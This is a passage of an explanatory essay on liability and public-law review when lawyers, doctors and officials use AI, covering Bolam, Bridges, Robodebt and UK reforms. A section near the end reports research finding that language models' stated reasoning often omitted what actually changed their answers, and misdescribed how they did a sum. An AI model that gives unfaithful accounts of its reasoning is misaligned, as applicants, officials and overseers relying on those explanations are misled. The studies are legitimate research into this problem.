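The word "influenced" is likely to cause trouble. Lawyers have pointed out that it could cover even routine preparation and research (Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*). For example, a witness might use an AI summary of old emails to work out the date of a meeting, and then write the statement without help. AI may then have influenced the date, even though the wording is the witness's own.

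People who represent themselves are a larger group. They have no professional duties, may not know that AI systems invent cases, and often cannot afford any other help. They were outside the working group's terms of reference, so it could only recommend that the Council and the rule committee urgently consider guidance for them.

### Doctors who follow or override a diagnosis

Medicine is more difficult because a doctor often has no database in which to look up the right answer. In the Law Commission's example, an AI system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. The patient might sue if the doctor follows the system when it is wrong and gives harmful, unnecessary treatment, or if the doctor overrides it when it is right and the cancer grows.

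A biopsy would settle many cases of this kind, but it is slower and riskier than looking up a citation. And if the system reports a clear scan and the doctor agrees, nobody will suspect a tumour or order a biopsy.

The usual test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept the practice as proper, although a court can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. At present, a radiologist who overrides the system after looking carefully at the scan would probably find respectable colleagues to support the decision. This defence will weaken if evidence accumulates that such overrides usually make things worse.

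No general rule about obeying the system would work. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The system will be right in 18 of these, so a doctor who always overrides it will get those 18 wrong. The doctor will be right in the other eight, and will abandon those correct diagnoses by always deferring to the system.

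A sensible doctor would want a particular reason to override the system, such as an earlier scan or a symptom missing from its data. The doctor would be wise to write the reason down, because a court can assess "the shadow is an old scar, visible in 2019" much more easily than a general feeling that the machine was wrong.

The Commission's evidence on how doctors compare with AI needs correcting. In an endnote, it cites a 2023 chest X-ray study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues for accuracy rates of 92% for AI alone, 74% for radiologists alone and 72% for radiologists with AI. These figures appear to come from a different experiment, with one error. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues scored the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians on written cases. The median score was about 92% for GPT-4 alone, 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 76% for physicians who could also use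 GPT-4.

The mix-up matters because the 72% figure makes it look as if AI help made doctors worse. In Goh's trial, doctors scored slightly higher with AI help, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The trial also tested doctors on only a handful of written cases, with the facts already gathered and organised, which is very different from having them read a scan.

Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Information about the patient's history did help. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

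Newer evidence on doctors working with AI is more encouraging. In a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system assessed the risk in each scan, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this arrangement found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work and no significant increase in false alarms. How the hospital divides the work may therefore matter more than any one doctor's decision to trust the system, and a court that looks only at the doctor could miss a more important mistake by the hospital.

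Results like these make it easier to argue that a professional should have used AI. The UKJT accepts that failing to use it can be negligent, judged by what a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have done (Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). The UKJT's examples of careless use include failing to investigate a tool properly, explain to clients how it is used, or check its output for errors and biases.

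For now, a claim for not using AI would be hard to win. A radiologist cannot use a product that the hospital has not bought, so the patient may have a better claim against the hospital, which could reply that it had other uses for the money. The patient must also prove that the omission caused the harm, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out. Evidence for this may be unusually easy to obtain, because an expert could run the old scan through the version of the product on sale at the time and see whether it finds the tumour. The patient would then have to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

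Doctors have reason to worry that they could be blamed whether or not they use AI. A radiologist may have no way of knowing that a system's training data contained few patients like the one being examined. The Commission suggests that developers or distributors might have a duty to tell users about such limits, but it acknowledges that the developer may not know about them either.

Some medical and legal researchers fear that clinicians will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in systems they do not control. Legally, this fear is somewhat overstated, because a doctor who reasonably relied on a system has not been negligent, and NHS employers normally pay the damages for their staff. But the doctor is the person the patient met, and will probably face the complaint and perhaps a regulator's investigation long before anyone examines the software.

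While preparing their recommendations, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which was set up to advise the Government, agreed that uncertainty about liability was "a significant blocker" to adoption (*National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*). The Commission's final report appeared on 10 September 2026. According to the health technology news site HTN, it recommends authorising products in stages, starting with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. It also calls for more regular reports on how devices perform and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks.

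Performance reports would help with faults that doctors cannot see. If a manufacturer warned hospitals that its system had begun to miss small tumours, a hospital that carried on as before would look careless. A doctor whose hospital never passed on the warning would have a good defence.

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, welcomed the National Commission's recognition of the "liability sink" risk. It agreed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the report did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in moving costs from doctors to developers, but its complaint is fair, since a patient who cannot hold the maker of pure software strictly liable has more reason to look for fault in the doctor. The Law Commission's October proposals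 would address this. The Government has not yet published its response to the National Commission. In the meantime, NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, has issued guidance on how its indemnity schemes work when NHS organisations use AI.

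## Public bodies that decide with AI

A person who is refused a visa or loses a place in council housing usually has no claim for damages, but may be able to seek judicial review. The court then examines whether the public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. Harshness alone does not make a decision unlawful, but ignoring something the official had to consider can.

The Law Commission thinks opacity may be a particular problem when public bodies use AI to make decisions, because so much of judicial review concerns how the official reached the decision. A negligence claimant who cannot explain an AI system's output can still point to tests the manufacturer skipped. A judicial review claim may depend entirely on how the decision was reached, and nobody may be able to explain how an opaque system reached it.

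Public bodies already use many automated tools. The Public Law Project, the charity that published *Public law litigation in the automated state*, keeps a register that had recorded 55 of them by 2025. The true number is probably higher, since the register includes only tools that somebody has found out about. Not all of these tools use machine learning. The Public Law Project (2021) described government systems that ranged from hand-written rules to statistical models. Some of these systems made the decision, while others only contributed to it.

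### Four rules about how officials decide

An official must take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. In the Commission's example of a spousal visa, relationship status is relevant and hair colour is not. A person who made the decision can explain what they considered, and the court can read the file. If a machine-learning system made it, the file may show that the system received a marriage certificate and a photograph, but not what difference either made.

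This uncertainty usually hurts the claimant, who has to prove that the decision was unlawful. The public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain its decision to the court fully and honestly, and a judge may hold an unexplained gap against it. But the public body may have no explanation to disclose.

The Commission is a little too pessimistic about detecting the influence of hair colour, because an expert can test for it without understanding the model. Suppose the expert runs 1,000 past applications through the system twice, changing only the hair colour in the photographs. If no recommendation changes, the expert can be 95% confident that hair colour alters the recommendation in no more than about 0.3% of similar cases. Nobody can run this test on a human official. However, the test only works for factors someone thinks to test, and the irrelevant factor in a real system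 is likely to be less obvious, such as a turn of phrase common among applicants from one country.

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but many statutes do, and courts sometimes require them. Where the duty exists, a letter giving only the model's score for an application would not be enough, because the reasons must let the person understand why the official reached the decision, which factors counted and whether there are grounds for a challenge.

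In *R (Ames) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency refused to disclose the calculator it had used to work out the fees it offered to barristers. The High Court held that the agency had breached its duty of transparency and clarity. The agency could have fixed this by disclosing the calculator, but disclosing a large neural network would not tell a barrister why the offer was low. A public body with an opaque model might do better to have an official study the evidence and write their own reasons. But the official must give the real reasons for the decision, not accept the model's score and then write an argument to fit it.

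Sometimes a public body must establish a fact before it has any power or duty to act. Section 20 of the Children Act 1989 requires a council to accommodate certain children in need, so the council has to know whether a person is a child. The Commission writes that courts give some deference to a council officer's judgement of age, and asks how much they should give to the judgement of an opaque AI system.

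The courts' approach to age makes this less of a problem than it seems. In *R (A) v Croydon* (2009), a case about the same section, the Supreme Court held that whether someone is a child is a question of fact that the court must decide for itself in a dispute. A judge would therefore not have to defer to the officer or the AI system. The system's estimate would be one piece of evidence, and its error rate for people like the claimant would matter much more than how it works.

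AI estimates of age may soon be common. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that the Home Office planned to use AI to estimate ages from faces when an asylum seeker's age was in doubt. It aimed to introduce the technology during 2026, subject to testing.

Suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. If officials treated everyone with an estimate of 18 or over as an adult, they would misclassify about 37% of people who had just turned 17. Raising the threshold to 23 would cut this to about 2%, but around 84% of people who had just turned 20 would also fall below it and need some other assessment. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a court can examine that choice without understanding the model. But the right to have a judge decide does little for a child who spends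 months living among adults and never reaches court.

A public body must not fetter its discretion by mechanically applying a rule or an AI system's output where the law requires judgement on the individual case. It can have a policy, but it must be willing to listen to someone with something new to say. The Commission worries that officials who habitually rely on an AI system will fetter their discretion in practice, and admits that it is hard to say how much reliance is too much.

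An official who accepts 98% of a system's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the system may be right 98% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore less useful than knowing whether officials have time to read the file and what happens when they disagree. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that officials using a Home Office immigration tool had to write an explanation if they rejected its recommendation, but not if they accepted it. That makes accepting the easier choice on a busy day. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based, so a badly designed form can encourage fettering of discretion without any machine learning. A department could measure rubber-stamping by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to a test queue and counting how many its officials catch.

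### Why a human signature may not be enough

Departments often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Commission points out that an error in the system's output can still affect that person's decision and make it unlawful. If the system wrongly reports that a couple has separated and an official refuses a visa for that reason, the official has honestly relied on something false. The official and the applicant may both be unable to find out where the error came from.

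People may also check less carefully when a machine has already given an answer. They may come to assume that a reliable system is infallible and stop monitoring it (automation complacency), or trust it over other sources of information (automation bias). Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1999 by asking students to monitor a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

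The simulator results came from students and may not apply to caseworkers. People also don't always give AI too much weight. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little. A department therefore needs to measure how its own staff respond to AI.

Overall mistakes can fall even when officials check less carefully. Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusal in 300 of 10,000 cases and officials catch 60% of these errors, leaving 120 wrongful refusals. A better system makes only 100 such errors, but the officials relax and catch just 20%, leaving 80. The public is better off, even though the human check has become much less valuable. The lower total does not help those 80 people, who might still have good grounds for judicial review.

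In *State v Loomis*, the case about the secret risk score, the offender argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because the human judge had also considered other factors and partly because the score drew on public data and the offender's own answers (Law Commission). This is a weak answer to the complaint about secrecy, because knowing what went into a score does not tell an offender how much each item counted or whether the formula used it sensibly.

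The Court of Appeal in England was stricter in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used live facial recognition software to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

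The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court thought this was understandable but did not accept it as an excuse for the police. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not consider this enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The court did not find that the software was actually biased.

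*Bridges* suggests a practical way to deal with opacity. The police can measure whether the software wrongly matches Black women more often than white men without knowing why it matches any two faces. A court can then ask whether the force measured this properly and what it did about the result.

An older rule requires officials to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision, and it might cover errors that the equality duty does not. In *Tameside*, a case from the 1970s, the education secretary ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered that the education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers'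 help. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the information officials must seek should include whether an AI system that influences a decision is suitable and reliable.

Courts apply the *Tameside* duty leniently. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI, and suggests closer review where a system threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because facts about reliability become central to a rational decision once an official relies heavily on the system. That may be true if a department made no checks, but a department that read only the supplier's accuracy figures might well meet the standard, so Craig's suggestion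 would give claimants more protection.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm an automated process can do before a court stops it. The government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Where the government lacked better information, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

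Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The formula would spread their annual income of A$26,000 evenly, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight. They would appear to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, although they had truthfully reported earning nothing. They would then have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

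In 2021 an Australian federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people under a scheme that averaged income to calculate debts. A Royal Commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that it could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the scheme continued because Carney's rulings were unpublished and bound nobody else.

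The opacity of machine learning had nothing to do with this, because anyone could follow the arithmetic. *Ames* involved a calculator. Even COMPAS, the program in *Loomis*, may have been quite simple. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. These cases are good evidence of the damage done by secrecy and poor oversight, but much weaker evidence of how a court would treat a model that its own makers cannot explain. Facial recognition does use machine learning, but the decision in *Bridges* depended on the force's failure to check the software, so the court did not need to explain any particular match.

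### Are officials any less opaque?

The double-standard objection that Zerilli and colleagues raised in 2019 has some force here, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and almost never mentioned the position. An official who dislikes an applicant's accent could likewise give sincere but mistaken reasons for a decision.

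The Commission points out that officials can at least be questioned, but cross-examination is rare in judicial review, where judges decide most cases on written statements. Notes made at the time and emails to colleagues matter more, as does the risk of serious trouble for an official who lies to the court.

A language model can also explain its answers, often fluently. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such explanations in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. An applicant who read the reasoning would usually not have learned what decided the answer.

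Another Anthropic study from 2025, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. The model correctly added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it wrongly described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages may be out of date. Even so, a department should not paste a model's explanation into a decision letter without evidence that the model's explanations are accurate. The Lindsey study offers some hope, because the researchers found the real method by looking inside the model. But the task was a simple sum, and tracing how a model weighed a 60-page asylum claim would be far harder.

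Zerilli and colleagues are right that perfect transparency is too much to ask of a machine when no official could provide it. But their argument gives less support to a department that wants to replace thousands of officials with one system, because a fault in that system can affect every applicant in the country on the same day. A prejudiced official affects only the cases they handle, and their colleagues may decide differently.

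### New rules and unfinished reforms

Parliament has already changed the rules on fully automated decisions. The old data protection law generally allowed significant decisions based solely on automated processing only if the person had explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary or the law authorised them. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with a broader permission, while keeping tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People subject to these decisions have the right to receive information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to Huq, these safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026.

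Summers (2025) warned in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that the bill would "quietly water down" an already imperfect limit on automation. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. For public bodies, the change may be smaller than these critics suggest, because the old law already permitted automated decisions that other legislation authorised.

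The bigger weakness is that the safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose two people lose their benefits because of the same faulty model. The one whose decision was fully automated has a specific right to human intervention, but the other, whose file an official read for ten minutes before agreeing with the model, may not. That second person can still seek judicial review, but may not know that AI played any part.

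Judicial review is also a poor way to find faults that affect many people. A claimant normally has three months at most to start a claim, needs the court's permission to continue, and usually challenges a single decision, whereas bias may only be visible across thousands. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) says that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, and calls creating a coherent legal framework for them arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. It is often unclear even whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.

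The programme, published in September 2025, therefore includes a project on automated decision-making in the public sector. The project is to identify important government systems and the legal barriers they face, then look for general solutions and work with particular departments. The Commission might recommend an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for individual areas of government, or only a guide to good practice. The New Zealand Law Commission is carrying out a similar review.

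Progress appears to be slow. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) has no entry for the project in its review of public law work and no paper on the subject among its publication targets for 2026–27. By September 2026 the project was not among the nine on the *Upcoming Projects* page, which lists work that has yet to start, so some scoping may have begun. A related project on how public bodies review their own decisions is on hold. This is a pity, because a good internal review could correct a faulty output much sooner and more cheaply than a court.

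The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to act sooner. In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee said that people often do not know AI is affecting their rights, and that the speed and scale of AI can spread harm very quickly. It gave the example of prisoners being profiled in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI.

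Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee's 20 recommendations would also place due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. This would help with the problem in *Bridges*, where the police were responsible for checking software whose maker would not reveal how it was trained. A police force can test the finished product, but the developer is better placed to find and correct the cause of a bias. The Government had two months to respond, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.
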